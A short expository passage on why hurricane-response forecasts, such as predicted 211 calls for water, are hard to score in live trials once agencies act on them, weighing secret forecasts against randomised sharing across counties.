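In 2019, a volunteer emergency team from Montgomery County, Maryland, worked with the Qatar Computing Research Institute during Hurricane Dorian. Purohit and colleagues cite this as a useful partnership, but a tool can be useful to people in an operations centre without predicting anything.

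A forecast is harder to score in a live trial if anyone acts on it. Suppose a model predicts that 500 households in a county will call 211 for water on Thursday. The county sends water on Wednesday, and only 50 households call. The forecast looks ten times too high, although 500 households might have called if the county had not sent water.

Researchers could avoid this by keeping the forecasts secret until the storm was over, while agencies planned as usual, but that could mean withholding a warning that might have helped someone. They could instead share forecasts for a random half of the counties and compare how quickly supplies reached people in each half. This would measure what planners care about most, but it would take many counties and probably several storms.

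The timing of hurricanes is also unpredictable. Isaias was the first Atlantic hurricane of 2026, according to CBS News' *Hurricane Isaias makes landfall on Gulf Coast as Category 2 storm* (2026). A team that had its trial ready when the season opened on 1 June would have waited more than four months to run it.
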